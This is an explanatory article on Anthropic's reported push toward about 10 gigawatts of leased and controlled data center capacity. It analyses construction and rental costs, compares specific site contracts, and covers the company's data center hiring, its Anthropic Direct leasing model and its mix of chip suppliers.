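# Anthropic's plan for 10 gigawatts of its own data center capacity

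## What was reported in February 2026, and how much 10 gigawatts is

In February 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, had hired several former Google data center managers and was discussing an expansion on the order of 10 gigawatts. Training Claude models and running them for customers takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, which are housed in data centers. The industry measures a data center's size by the electrical power it can draw, and a gigawatt is one billion watts.

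Other outlets repeated that figure in two different forms. The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans to build its own AI infrastructure* quotes The Information as reporting that Anthropic had internally discussed "securing at least 10 gigawatts of capacity" over several years, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Sherwood News' *Anthropic staffing up to build as much as 10 gigawatts’ worth* says Anthropic may be planning to build "up to" 10 gigawatts. "At least" is probably right, because The Decoder quotes the original phrase while Sherwood News paraphrases it. 董's *紧跟OpenAI！Anthropic拟签1吉瓦算力租约，中期目标剑指10吉瓦*, a June 2026 article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, also gives the goal as at least 10 gigawatts, citing a later story from The Information.

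A company can "secure" capacity by renting computers, leasing a building or constructing one. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had so far rented computing from cloud providers and intended to start leasing data centers, a more modest plan than the word "build" in both headlines suggests. A company that leases a data center controls what happens inside but doesn't own the building, so Anthropic's "own" capacity mostly means capacity under its control.

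Neither summary mentions a signed contract for the 10 gigawatts, a list of sites, or any date more exact than "several years". Anthropic had made the hires but was still discussing the 10 gigawatts internally. The Decoder also noted that a startup without a strong credit rating needs powerful partners to back a project of this size, as Google had already done for one data center in Louisiana. News of the first preliminary leases came only in June, when The Star's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* (2026), carrying a Reuters story, reported more than a dozen, with a combined capacity of more than 1 gigawatt.

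### Where Anthropic's computing came from

Up to February 2026, Anthropic ran mainly on computers owned by Amazon and Google. Its work with Amazon began in 2023 and includes Project Rainier, a very large cluster (a group of computers wired together to work on one job). In April 2026, Anthropic said it was using over one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips.

The arrangement with Google grew sharply in October 2025. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025) describes a deal for up to one million TPUs (tensor processing units), the AI chips that Google designs with the chip company Broadcom. Anthropic valued the expansion at tens of billions of dollars and expected it to bring well over a gigawatt online in 2026. Google Cloud (2025) wrote the same day that Anthropic would have "access to" the chips, which accurately describes a cloud rental, where the provider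 keeps the machines in a building it controls and the customer pays to use them.

On 12 November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion investment in data centers in Texas and New York, with more sites to follow. It would build them with Fluidstack, a London-based company that develops and runs AI data centers. Anthropic said that the sites would be designed for its own workloads and come online throughout 2026, and that the project would create about 800 permanent jobs and 2,400 construction jobs. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) called it the first major build-out that the company had taken on directly, without going through Amazon or Google. So the February discussions were about expanding an effort that Anthropic had already begun.

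It is hard to say how much capacity the $50 billion would buy. Anthropic praised Fluidstack for "rapid delivery of gigawatts of power" but gave no capacity figure for the Texas and New York sites. O'Brien (2025), in the Associated Press report *Anthropic says new $50B investment in data centers will create about 800*, noted that the company had disclosed neither the exact locations nor the source of electricity. TeraWulf, which develops data centers for cryptocurrency mining, had earlier revealed Google-backed projects with Fluidstack in the same two states and declined to comment on the announcement. Lockwood, whose website lists Fluidstack's projects, leaves open whether Anthropic's sites are new or overlap with those of TeraWulf and of Cipher, another Fluidstack partner. If they overlap, adding up the capacity in press releases would count some megawatts twice.

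### What a data center consists of

The Monarch Compute Campus in Mason County, West Virginia, is a useful example because unusually detailed figures for it are public. Nscale, a London company that launched in 2024, is developing the campus, and in August 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the computers in the campus's first building.

A data center at this scale needs a lot of land. Nscale says the Monarch site covers 2,250 acres. Most data centers get their electricity from the public grid, through a high-voltage connection and a substation whose transformers lower the voltage, but Monarch will burn natural gas in its own power plant. The building is comparatively simple. It has large halls for racks of computers, electrical rooms, and batteries that keep the computers running through a power interruption.

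Cooling takes up much of the remaining engineering, since nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. At Monarch the coolant circulates in a closed loop, so the campus reuses its water instead of evaporating it. An Nscale representative quoted in *AI data center aims for 2027 launch, 700 permanent jobs*, a local report, expected very little water use for that reason. The chips at Monarch, from Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, are mounted in servers with memory and ordinary processors. A fast internal network joins the servers, because training a large model means splitting one calculation across many thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. Fiber-optic lines connect the site to its users.

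Some of the power a data center draws runs pumps, fans and chillers, and transformers lose a little more as heat. The rest is the site's usable compute power, which engineers also call the critical IT load. If the ratio of total power to usable power is 1.2, a plausible value for a modern site, a campus that draws 10 gigawatts runs 8.3 gigawatts of computers, while a campus with 10 gigawatts of computers has to draw 12. The two readings of "10 gigawatts" therefore differ by about 1.7 gigawatts of computers, which is more than the whole first phase of Monarch. Neither summary of The Information's story specifies which one Anthropic's executives meant.

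Generating capacity is a third quantity that people mix up with these two. Monarch will have 2.16 gigawatts of gas generation for 1.35 gigawatts of computing, a ratio of 1.6, according to *Microsoft's Monarch Option* by measuredai. Cooling and losses probably explain only part of the difference. A campus without a grid connection to fall back on needs spare generators for when others fail or need maintenance, so some of the 2.16 gigawatts will normally stand idle. A headline that gave the campus's generating capacity instead of its computing capacity would make it look 60 percent larger.

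### The size of 10 gigawatts

The usual comparison is with households. TechInformed equates 26 gigawatts with the power used by 20 million US homes, so 10 gigawatts would power about 7.7 million. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) implies a lower figure. It counts 177 gigawatts of gas plants that developers plan to build for data centers' own use, and estimates that these could power 65 percent of US homes. At that rate, 10 gigawatts would power 3.7 percent of homes, or roughly five million. The figure may well be lower because gas plants do not run at full output all year. 董 compares 10 gigawatts with the power needed for ten cities the size of San Francisco or Denver.

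Data centers drawing 10 gigawatts continuously would use about 88 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. The United States uses a little over 4,000, so that would be about 2 percent of the total. The Decoder puts the share used by all US data centers at 4.4 percent in 2024, so Anthropic was discussing capacity that could use nearly half as much electricity as all of them did that year.

The number was less extraordinary within the industry. O'Brien cites a report by the investment bank TD Cowen that the leading cloud providers leased more than 7.4 gigawatts of US data center capacity in the third quarter of 2025, more than in all of 2024. By The Decoder's count, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had announced partnerships for at least 10 gigawatts with Nvidia, 10 with Broadcom, up to 6 with the chip maker AMD and 4.5 with the cloud company Oracle. These figures can't simply be added together,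 because a deal for chips and a deal for a building may cover the same gigawatt, and The Decoder leaves open whether the plans will materialize at all. For Anthropic, 10 gigawatts was a big step. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, puts the company's 2025 capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, a seventh of what it was discussing.

### What it costs to build

Sherwood News estimated that 10 gigawatts would cost something like $500 billion, based on OpenAI executives reportedly saying that a 1-gigawatt data center costs about $50 billion to build. CNBC, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Google Cloud Deal Includes 1 Million TPUs, 1 GW of Capacity*, had used the same $50 billion figure the previous October and said that roughly $35 billion of it typically goes on chips.

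董 reports that a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio, which OpenAI was negotiating to lease in June 2026, would cost at least $500 billion when complete. This is consistent with the widely repeated figure from OpenAI's executives, but it offers little independent support because the campus is also OpenAI's project.

The Monarch campus is a better check. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports an estimated cost of $71 billion for its three buildings, which total 1.35 gigawatts, including $47 billion for AI processors. That is $52.6 billion per gigawatt, with $34.8 billion (66 percent) for processors and $17.8 billion for everything else (land, power, buildings, cooling, network). Both the total and the split are very close to CNBC's.

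These are estimates for a campus that is still under construction, with its first phase due in early 2028 according to Nscale (2026), and the published cost has varied widely. In April 2026 the local report described Monarch as a $40 billion investment. Nscale's web page gave "more than $20 billion" in June and more than $69 billion by August, for nearly the same capacity. It is more likely that the June figure left out the processors than that the price more than tripled over the summer, since $20 billion is close to the $24 billion that remains of the $71 billion when processors are excluded.

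The same ambiguity appears in the *Kentucky Statewide Data Center Report* (2026) from NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies. The report models a standard 400-megawatt AI data center with a total capital investment of about $4.0 billion. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt, a fifth of the usual number and well below even Monarch's cost without processors. The figure is hard to explain unless it excludes the servers. A reader comparing data center prices therefore has to check whether each one includes the chips.

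At Monarch's rates, the $50 billion for Anthropic's Fluidstack program would pay for a little under 1 gigawatt if it covers processors, or about 2.8 gigawatts if it covers everything except processors. Anthropic's use of the plural "gigawatts" fits the second reading better, but it is weak evidence.

A cost of $50 billion per gigawatt may also be somewhat high for Anthropic in particular. Monarch uses Nvidia processors, while Anthropic planned to fill its leased data centers with TPUs, according to 董. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, expects custom chips from Broadcom to make up more than 70 percent of Anthropic's computing by the end of the decade and thinks they could be more cost-effective. With chips at two-thirds of the total, a 30 percent discount on them would cut the cost of the whole site by about 20 percent.

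### What a tenant pays

None of this is a forecast of Anthropic's own spending, because the company that builds a data center is usually not the one that uses it. In August 2026, for example, the Australian financial group Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, a company that will develop data centers and lease them to Anthropic. Funds managed by Macquarie will own it together with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Dina (2026) writes in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* that Anthropic pays rent and neither owns nor funds the buildings.

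The rent depends mainly on whether it includes chips. 22V Research gives about $16 million per megawatt per year for recent deals that include Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and about $2 million for a powered shell, which is a building with an electrical supply where the tenant installs its own computers. Anthropic's contract at Monarch is consistent with the first figure. Channel Insider reports that it is worth $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts, or $16.3 million per megawatt per year.

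| | Per gigawatt | For 10 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Construction, at the figure attributed to OpenAI executives | $50 billion | $500 billion |
| Construction, at Monarch's estimated cost | $52.6 billion | $526 billion |
| Monarch's processors alone | $34.8 billion | $348 billion |
| Monarch without processors | $17.8 billion | $178 billion |
| Yearly rent with chips, from 22V Research | $16 billion | $160 billion |
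| Yearly rent of a powered shell, from 22V Research | $2 billion | $20 billion |

A tenant that rents everything can pay far more than the construction cost. The six-year Monarch contract comes to $98 billion per gigawatt, nearly double what the campus costs to build. The rent has to cover the provider's running costs, interest and profit, and recover the price of the chips before newer ones make them hard to rent out again. Renting a powered shell for six years costs $12 billion per gigawatt, but the tenant also has to spend about $35 billion on processors, plus the cost of networking, staff and usually electricity. Much of that is due before the site has earned anything.

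The length of a contract also matters. Channel Insider lists a deal of $9.1 billion over 20 years between Anthropic and Riot Platforms, a bitcoin mining company. It calls this a compute deal, but 20 years is a normal term for a building and a very long one for processors, so the money is probably rent for space and power. Anthropic would then pay about $455 million a year, not including the chips. If a total combines such a contract with one like Monarch's, the average per gigawatt has no clear meaning. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), relaying The Information, put Anthropic's agreements since October 2025 at $517 billion for 14.8 gigawatts, or about $35 billion per gigawatt. This is well under the construction cost, but it doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic got a bargain.

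In February, Sherwood News contrasted the $500 billion with the $180 billion that Anthropic had told investors it would spend on AI servers through 2029. The same caution applies here, because the $500 billion includes buildings and power plants that a tenant's landlord would pay for. At Monarch's prices, $180 billion would buy enough processors for about 5 gigawatts. If the money was for renting servers at $16 million per megawatt per year, it would pay for an average of about 2.8 gigawatts over the four years from 2026. Either way, the budget was too small for 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029, unless chips became much cheaper or someone else paid for them.

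## The people Anthropic hired and what their jobs are

The Decoder names three people Anthropic hired. Brett Rogers and Winnie Leung came from Google, and Leung was already working at Anthropic when The Information's story appeared. Tim Hughes came from Stack Infrastructure, which develops data centers for large technology companies, so the usual summary of the story, that Anthropic hired former Google data center managers, is only partly right. Before Stack, Hughes spent more than eight years in data center jobs at Meta, according to CRN's *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (2026).

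Construction Digital's *Why has Anthropic Hired Google Leader in Data Centre Push?* has the fullest list of hires up to spring 2026. Oladimeji (2026) reported one more, Sham Parmar, in June.

| Person | Work at Anthropic | Came from | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Hughes | Head of energy, leasing and land | Stack Infrastructure | February 2026 |
| Sana Ouji | Energy lead | Google, over 6 years | Around April 2026 |
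| Ariel Horowitz | Energy team | US Department of Energy | March 2026 |
| Winnie Leung | Head of data center infrastructure | Google, over 20 years | Before February 2026 |
| Brett Rogers | Construction | Google, 6 years | By February 2026 |
| Liwen Mao | Data center design lead | Google | By spring 2026 |
| Adam Johnson | Data center electrical lead | Google | By spring 2026 |
| Zach Miller | Data center operations manager | Google, 17 years | By spring 2026 |
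| Peter Sarossy | Data center security engineering | Google, 20 years | January 2026 |
| Sham Parmar | Supply chain lead, power and cooling | Meta, 8 years | June 2026 |

Seven of the ten came from Google. Construction Digital believes that Soheil Farshchian, who led data center system architecture there, has joined as well.

### Finding sites and agreeing leases

Hughes's title closely matches that of a job Anthropic had advertised, so the advertisement, *Head of Data Center Leasing, Location and Energy*, probably describes his work well. His first priority would have been "in-flight deals delivering in the next 18 months", so Anthropic was already negotiating for capacity before it filled the post. The new head also had to set up a leasing program from scratch, which involves getting to know brokers and developers, keeping a log of buildings that may become available, and matching them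 to the computing that Anthropic expects to need.

A promising site can fail because the ground can't support the building, the local government won't allow a data center there, or the utility has no power to spare. The developer also has to be credible, with an experienced team, a realistic schedule, enough workers nearby and suppliers who can deliver. Outside consultants check much of this, using standards that Hughes's team writes.

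One check is specific to AI. When thousands of chips start or pause a calculation together, a site's electricity demand can change by many megawatts within seconds, which disturbs the voltage and frequency of the local grid. The team has to find out whether the utility can tolerate these swings or whether the site needs batteries or other equipment to smooth them out.

If a site passes, Anthropic has to decide how much rent to accept, for how many years, and what the landlord owes if the building is late. Hughes's years at Stack should help, because someone who has worked for a developer knows roughly what a building costs, what return its owner needs, and which promised dates are unrealistic. In *Transaction Principal*, a posting for a London-based job, Anthropic also gives extra credit to candidates from the development side of the industry. The person hired would invite bids from developers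 across Europe, negotiate letters of intent, and get Anthropic's lawyers, engineers and finance staff to agree before the company signed a lease. Anthropic warned applicants that "this is not an established leasing org".

The work was further along in the United States, where Anthropic had signed a dozen or more preliminary leases by June 2026. Hughes's team presumably handled them.

### Securing the power

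Accounts differ on who runs the energy team. Business Chief's *Anthropic's Power Pivot* says Ouji leads it, while CRN lists Hughes as head of energy. Darley (2026) gives Ouji's new title as "energy lead", and Anthropic had advertised separate jobs for an energy lead and a head of leasing and energy, with a lower salary range for the energy lead ($365,000 to $435,000, against $405,000 to $485,000). So Ouji most likely runs energy within the larger group that Hughes heads.

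According to Anthropic's *Data Center Energy Lead* job posting, the role is to secure power in blocks of several hundred megawatts. Before a data center that size can connect to the grid, the utility and the regional grid operator study whether their lines and substations can carry the load, and many other projects are usually waiting for the same studies. The energy lead has to know where spare capacity exists, which upgrades would free up more, and when to sign a contract for the electricity. This affects the choice of sites, because cheap land is of little use if the grid connection will take six years.

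Anthropic asked for contracts that prioritize speed and scale, and it makes sense that price didn't come first. At the rents discussed earlier, a gigawatt of computing capacity, including chips, is worth about $1.3 billion a month, while its electricity would cost about $44 million a month at $60 per megawatt-hour. A company in that position would pay double for electricity to open a few months sooner.

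Horowitz saw the same process from the government's side as deputy director of grid modernization at the Department of Energy. That experience is valuable because the energy team also deals with regulators. In August 2026, Anthropic advertised a similar job in Europe for someone who could find the fastest route to power, whether from the grid or from on-site generators, "while maintaining social license", meaning without losing the acceptance of people who live nearby.

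### Designing the building and getting it finished

Leung, Mao and Johnson have to specify what goes into the building, including how much power each rack of computers will draw, how coolant will reach it, how much backup equipment to install and how the network cables will run. These choices depend on one another. Denser racks shorten the cables between chips, for example, but need stronger floors and more cooling in each spot. Outside firms do some of the drawing and building. Anthropic's *Data Center Design Execution Lead* places the infrastructure team between these engineering, construction and development firms and the company's own users of computing.

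Rogers led data center construction at Google, but the work is different for a tenant, because the landlord usually hires the contractors. Anthropic's *Senior Data Center Capacity Delivery Manager* describes a job on building sites that Anthropic doesn't control. The manager spends at least 60 percent of the time at project sites, has no large team of direct reports, and has to persuade the developer, the general contractor and the trades to work faster without compromising safety or quality. The manager also has to confirm that a deal is sound after the letter of intent and before the lease is signed. After that, the manager is the landlord's main contact and hands the finished building to the teams that install the network and computers.

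Other staff coordinate this across sites. A program manager tracks construction schedules and equipment deliveries and agrees on what counts as a finished building, according to Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Data Center Infrastructure*. Parmar buys power and cooling equipment, some of which has to be ordered long before the building is ready for it. Once a site opens, operations staff take over. Anthropic's *Data Center Facility Operations Lead* describes a job looking after the mechanical, electrical and control systems.

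### Why a cloud customer can do without them

A company that only rents cloud computers needs almost none of these people, because a provider such as Amazon or Google finds the land, applies for the grid connection, designs the cooling and employs the technicians. The customer negotiates how many chips it will get, when and at what price. A very large customer might employ a few experts to check whether its provider's new buildings are on schedule, but it has no reason to hire an electrical lead.

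The Fluidstack program changed this for Anthropic. Anthropic described those data centers as "custom built" for it, so someone had to tell Fluidstack what to build. Mistakes also become more expensive. A cloud customer can leave an unsuitable building when its contract ends, but a tenant with a 20-year lease may have to keep using a bad cooling design through several generations of chips.

Experience at Google is especially relevant because Anthropic planned to fill its leased buildings with TPUs. For most of their history, these chips ran almost entirely in Google's own data centers, so few people elsewhere have designed a building around them. Google has cooled TPUs with liquid since 2018 and connects thousands of them into a single unit called a pod, which makes the layout of the power, pipes and cables part of the computer's design. Nvidia's systems raise similar problems, but the details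 differ.

Google can build with its own money, and any landlord would want it as a tenant. Its former managers may therefore have had little practice negotiating good terms for a young company without a strong credit rating, so Hughes's background complements theirs.

### Other arrivals up to December 2026

Several prominent hires who are often counted as part of the data center push work mostly on something else. In April 2026 Eric Boyd, who had run Microsoft's AI platform, became Anthropic's head of infrastructure. Anthropic's chief technology officer, Rahul Patil, describes the job in Fierce Network's *Anthropic snags Microsoft exec as new infrastructure chief* as building and scaling AI infrastructure for research and products. "Infrastructure" here probably means mainly the computing systems that Claude runs on, since Boyd's experience is in cloud platforms, not land or construction.

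Ross Nordeen, a co-founder of Elon Musk's company xAI, joined in May to "focus on compute". CRN writes that Nordeen oversees Anthropic's computing power and its expansion, but it may be exaggerating the role, since it lists the position as "technical staff". In August, Anthropic hired Amir Salek, who ran Google's TPU business until 2022. Salek works on chips and reports to James Bradbury in the compute team, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware*.

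A hire in October was closer to the original plan. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic* that Google's head of data center design, apparently John M. Wilson, had moved to Anthropic, and linked the move to the company's ambitions in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

Anthropic had started recruiting abroad in the spring. The Decoder's *Anthropic is building its first data center team outside the US* reported leasing jobs in London and Sydney. The News International's *Anthropic hires 8 for Asia-Pacific data center expansion* (2026) followed in June. Despite the headline, the eight jobs in Australia and Japan were openings, which show only that Anthropic was looking for people. The list of people above may also be out of date in places, since people tend to publicize new jobs more than departures.

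### How much the hiring says about the plan

The hiring is good evidence that Anthropic was serious about controlling data centers and had been preparing for some time. Its *Data Center Energy Lead* posting dates from 4 November 2025, eight days before the Fluidstack announcement and three months before The Information's story. The operations jobs suggest that Anthropic also wanted to run the buildings, since a tenant that left this to its landlord would need far fewer operations staff. This fits the June 2026 Reuters report, carried by the radio station 93.3 The Drive, that Anthropic planned to "lease and manage" its own data centers.

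It is less clear whether Anthropic meant to develop any sites itself. The London leasing job includes preparing projects for construction "through a developer or directly". Anthropic also wanted an in-house lawyer with experience of large construction contracts and project finance. Owners normally deal with these, but a tenant's lawyer needs to understand them too, since a dispute between a landlord and its builder or lender can delay the tenant's building.

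The order of the jobs suggests that Anthropic has moved from looking for sites to managing a collection of them. It began with energy and leasing, which makes sense because sites and grid connections take the longest to obtain. The supply chain lead came in June 2026. In August, Anthropic advertised for a *Data Center Portfolio Lead* to follow every site from negotiation to operation and to replace "case-by-case execution" with a proper program. It also sought an *Energy Scheduling & Portfolio Lead* to compare the energy it had contracted with the computing it planned across its "non-cloud data center portfolio". A company with only one or two sites would hardly need either job. There were exceptions to this order, as a few design, security and operations people arrived early.

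The hiring is very weak evidence of whether the plan was for 10 gigawatts or for two. At 400 megawatts per deal, 10 gigawatts would take 25 deals and 2 gigawatts would take five, but Anthropic would need a leasing head, an energy lead and a design lead in either case.

Hiring is also cheap. Twenty people paid $485,000 each, the top of the highest salary range, would cost $9.7 million a year before equity and benefits. At the $2 million per megawatt that 22V Research gives for a powered shell, the same money would rent about 5 megawatts. Anthropic could therefore have hired the whole team, looked at the market and dropped the plan at little cost. It has good reason to want that option, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that misjudging growth by even a year could be enough to "go bankrupt".

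Even a good team depends on local governments to grant permits, utilities to build connections, and investors to fund many of the buildings, as with Theseus. Large purchases are stronger evidence of commitment than job titles. In November 2026, Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators for $3.4 billion, according to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026).

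## Renting computers, leasing a building or owning it

Anthropic is adding leased buildings to its cloud rentals. In its version of leasing, which it calls Anthropic Direct, partners provide and run dedicated buildings, and Anthropic leases the chips that go into them.

| | Cloud rental | Data center lease | Anthropic Direct | Full ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Provider controls it and pays | Landlord controls it and pays | Partner controls it and pays | Company controls it and pays |
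| Building | Provider designs it and pays | Landlord pays, tenant influences the design | Partner pays, Anthropic influences the design | Company designs it and pays |
| Power | Provider arranges it and pays | Landlord usually arranges it, tenant usually pays | Partner arranges it, Anthropic pays at some sites | Company arranges it and pays |
| Chips | Provider buys them, customer picks from what is on offer | Tenant chooses them, then buys or leases them | Anthropic chooses and leases them | Company chooses and buys them |
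| Daily operation | Provider runs the building and the computers | Landlord usually runs the building, tenant runs the computers | Partners run the site for Anthropic | Company runs everything or hires an operator |

"Pays" in this table means putting up the money first. Whoever builds a site expects to recover the cost through rent, so the company that uses the computers pays for all of it eventually.

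Anthropic owns very little. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). That is about an eighth of what a landlord expects to spend on buildings for one Anthropic site in Kentucky.

### Two contracts compared

The Kentucky landlord is TeraWulf, the developer that also has projects with Fluidstack. In July 2026 it signed a 20-year lease with Anthropic for a campus in Hawesville, on the site of a closed aluminum smelter. TeraWulf (2026) expects about $19 billion in rent over the lease for 401 megawatts of usable compute power. The first part should open in the second half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028.

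The rent covers the buildings and their cooling and electrical equipment, but not the computers. In an energy plan for the state government, TeraWulf puts its spending on buildings and site infrastructure at $3.5 to $4.0 billion and expects Anthropic to fund about $10 billion of computers.

The $45 billion Nscale contract in West Virginia is a cloud rental, so its price of $16.3 million per megawatt per year includes the Nvidia chips.

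The Kentucky lease averages $2.4 million per megawatt per year, about a seventh as much. Rent starts as TeraWulf delivers each part of the campus and rises over time, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf's $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*, so the early years will cost less. The average is close to the going rate. Fluidstack's 25-year lease of a 168-megawatt campus in Abernathy, Texas, is worth about $9.5 billion, or $2.3 million per megawatt per year.

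Most of the gap comes from the chips. A fair comparison of the two contracts includes the cost of the computers that Anthropic must supply in Kentucky. If Anthropic pays for them in equal installments over six years at 10 percent interest, they add $5.7 million per megawatt per year at TeraWulf's estimated cost of $10 billion. If they cost as much as the processors at Nscale's campus, they add $8.0 million.

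Electricity adds less to the cost. TeraWulf expects a 3 percent local tax on the site's electricity purchases to raise about $7 million a year, so the annual bill should be about $233 million, or $0.6 million per megawatt. TeraWulf signed the supply contract but probably passes the cost on to its tenant, since few landlords would fix a rent for 20 years while paying market prices for power.

| Cost per megawatt per year | TeraWulf site, Kentucky | Nscale site, West Virginia |
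|---|---|---|
| Rent | $2.4 million | $16.3 million |
| Computers | $5.7 to $8.0 million | In the rent |
| Electricity | $0.6 million | Normally in the rent |
| Total | $8.7 to $10.9 million | $16.3 million |

On these assumptions, the leased site costs between half and two-thirds as much as the rented one. It would still be cheaper if Anthropic had to pay off the chips in four years instead of six, which would raise the Kentucky total to between $10.8 million and $13.9 million.

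Anthropic wouldn't save the whole difference. It would also pay for technicians, repairs and spare parts, and perhaps for network equipment that the $10 billion leaves out. Nscale carries the risk that its chips become outdated. Nscale is also a young company that only filed for its stock market listing in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*), so it probably borrows at higher rates than Amazon or Google. A megawatt of Nvidia chips may also do a different amount of work than a megawatt of whatever Anthropic installs in Kentucky.

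Owning the Kentucky buildings might be cheaper still. A loan of $3.75 billion at 8 percent over 20 years would cost about $380 million a year, compared with an average rent of $950 million, although an owner would also pay for maintenance, staff and property taxes. But at TeraWulf's costs, buildings for 10 gigawatts of computers would require $87 billion to $100 billion, not including chips. Anthropic would also have to find the sites. TeraWulf's smelter came with high-voltage lines and a working substation, and a company starting with an empty field could wait years for the same connection.

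### How Anthropic Direct works

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. According to the filing, as quoted by Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic's strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator [AI chip] investments".

Anthropic secures the building first because, on the Kentucky numbers, an empty campus costs less than idle computers. If the computers arrive late, Anthropic pays up to $79 million a month in rent for a campus it can't use. If the campus is late, it pays about $190 million a month in installments on computers that lose value while idle. Signing the lease first also gives Anthropic time to see which chips are best and how much computing its customers want before it commits to the computers, which make up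 more than 70 percent of the site's cost.

Anthropic can't wait long to choose its chips, however. Global Data Center Hub reports that the company obtains computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it can use it. The Kentucky campus should be full by early 2028, so on that schedule Anthropic would order its chips between mid-2026 and early 2027. It may have had to choose some of them within months of signing the lease.

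Accounts differ on who supplies the chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, writes that the partners will secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and that Anthropic will lease the computing it needs from them. That arrangement would be hard to distinguish from cloud rental. Global Data Center Hub says Anthropic leases the chips directly, in separate contracts. This is more likely to be right, because Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom run for five years, while some of its power and building contracts run for 20. The research group Epoch AI also found separate loans for the chips and the buildings in Anthropic's program with Fluidstack.

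Anthropic says the first Anthropic Direct facility began operating in 2026. Anthropic names a Fluidstack company as a provider of data center development and operations, so the facility is probably one of the sites that Anthropic promised in November 2025 to bring online during 2026. Forlini is therefore probably wrong that Anthropic began signing purchase commitments and leases for the program around 30 September 2026. That may instead be the cutoff date for Anthropic's count of its contracts.

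The S-1 also changes how to read Anthropic's job postings for operations managers, which had suggested that the company wanted to run the buildings itself. If partners run the buildings, these managers probably supervise the partners, at least at the first sites.

### Why Anthropic wants more control

The most obvious reason is cost. A cloud provider charges customers for the chips, the cost of running them and a profit. A tenant that brings its own chips avoids the provider's profit on the chips, which are the most expensive part. Anthropic expects Anthropic Direct to bring "long-term economic advantages" and to take a growing share of its computing spending.

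董 adds that a tenant gains influence over the price and supply of chips, and later over server racks and network equipment. A cloud customer gets the chips its provider chooses to buy, while a company that orders its own can negotiate with the manufacturer and reserve a share of future production. By June 2026, Anthropic had agreed to buy $20 billion worth of TPUs from Broadcom.

Supply matters to Anthropic because it has been short of computing power for years. Anthropic says in the S-1 that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", and that it has underestimated its needs in the past. According to Channel Insider, Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that surging demand had caused "inevitable strain" and made its service slower and less reliable at peak times.

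Anthropic also depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all supply it with computing, own stakes in it, buy its products and compete with it. Anthropic warns investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" when chips are scarce. They can also see how much computing Anthropic uses, and could infer its plans from that.

Anthropic's contract with Elon Musk's company SpaceX illustrates this danger. According to SpaceX's S-1, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computers in SpaceX's Colossus data centers. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. SpaceX was training Grok 5, a competitor to Claude, in one of the same data centers. If SpaceX decided it needed the machines for Grok, Anthropic would have three months to find replacements.

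A 20-year lease protects Anthropic from that. The Kentucky lease also has two five-year renewal options, which could keep Anthropic there for 30 years.

Leasing reduces Anthropic's dependence on Google much less than its dependence on Amazon and Microsoft. The buildings are meant for Google's TPUs, and Anthropic was asking Google to guarantee the rent. Google would lose some business as a cloud provider and gain some as a chip designer, but Anthropic would still need its cooperation. Amazon and Microsoft would not need to be involved in the leased buildings.

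Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, seems to expect the change. 董 quotes him as saying that it makes sense for Anthropic or OpenAI to build their own data centers over time.

### Four kinds of chip

Claude models run on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD. The choice of chip partly determines the kind of contract. Amazon designed Trainium for its own cloud, so using it has generally meant renting from Amazon. Anthropic can rent TPUs from Google or put them in a leased building. Nvidia and AMD sell to almost anyone, so their chips fit every column of the table at the start of this section.

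AMD is the newest of the four suppliers. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs and that AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. (Channel Insider calls this a $5 billion server deal, but it seems to have confused the investment with the price of the chips.) Forkast expects the first of these GPUs, from AMD's MI450 series, in the first half of 2027. They will need buildings around the time the first Kentucky halls should open.

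Anthropic can use such a mixture because it has written software that assigns each piece of work to a suitable chip. Forlini reports that this took "years of significant investment". Customers' requests are relatively easy to spread around because each is small and separate, so the software can send it wherever a suitable chip is available or cheap. Training a large model is much harder to move because it ties up thousands of chips in one place. Engineers also have to adapt and tune the model's code for each chip family, and repeat some of that work for each new generation.

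The software makes leasing safer. Anthropic can sign a lease before it knows which chip supplier will offer the best price a year later, and each supplier knows Anthropic could buy from another. If one supplier is late, Anthropic may be able to fill the building with another's chips.

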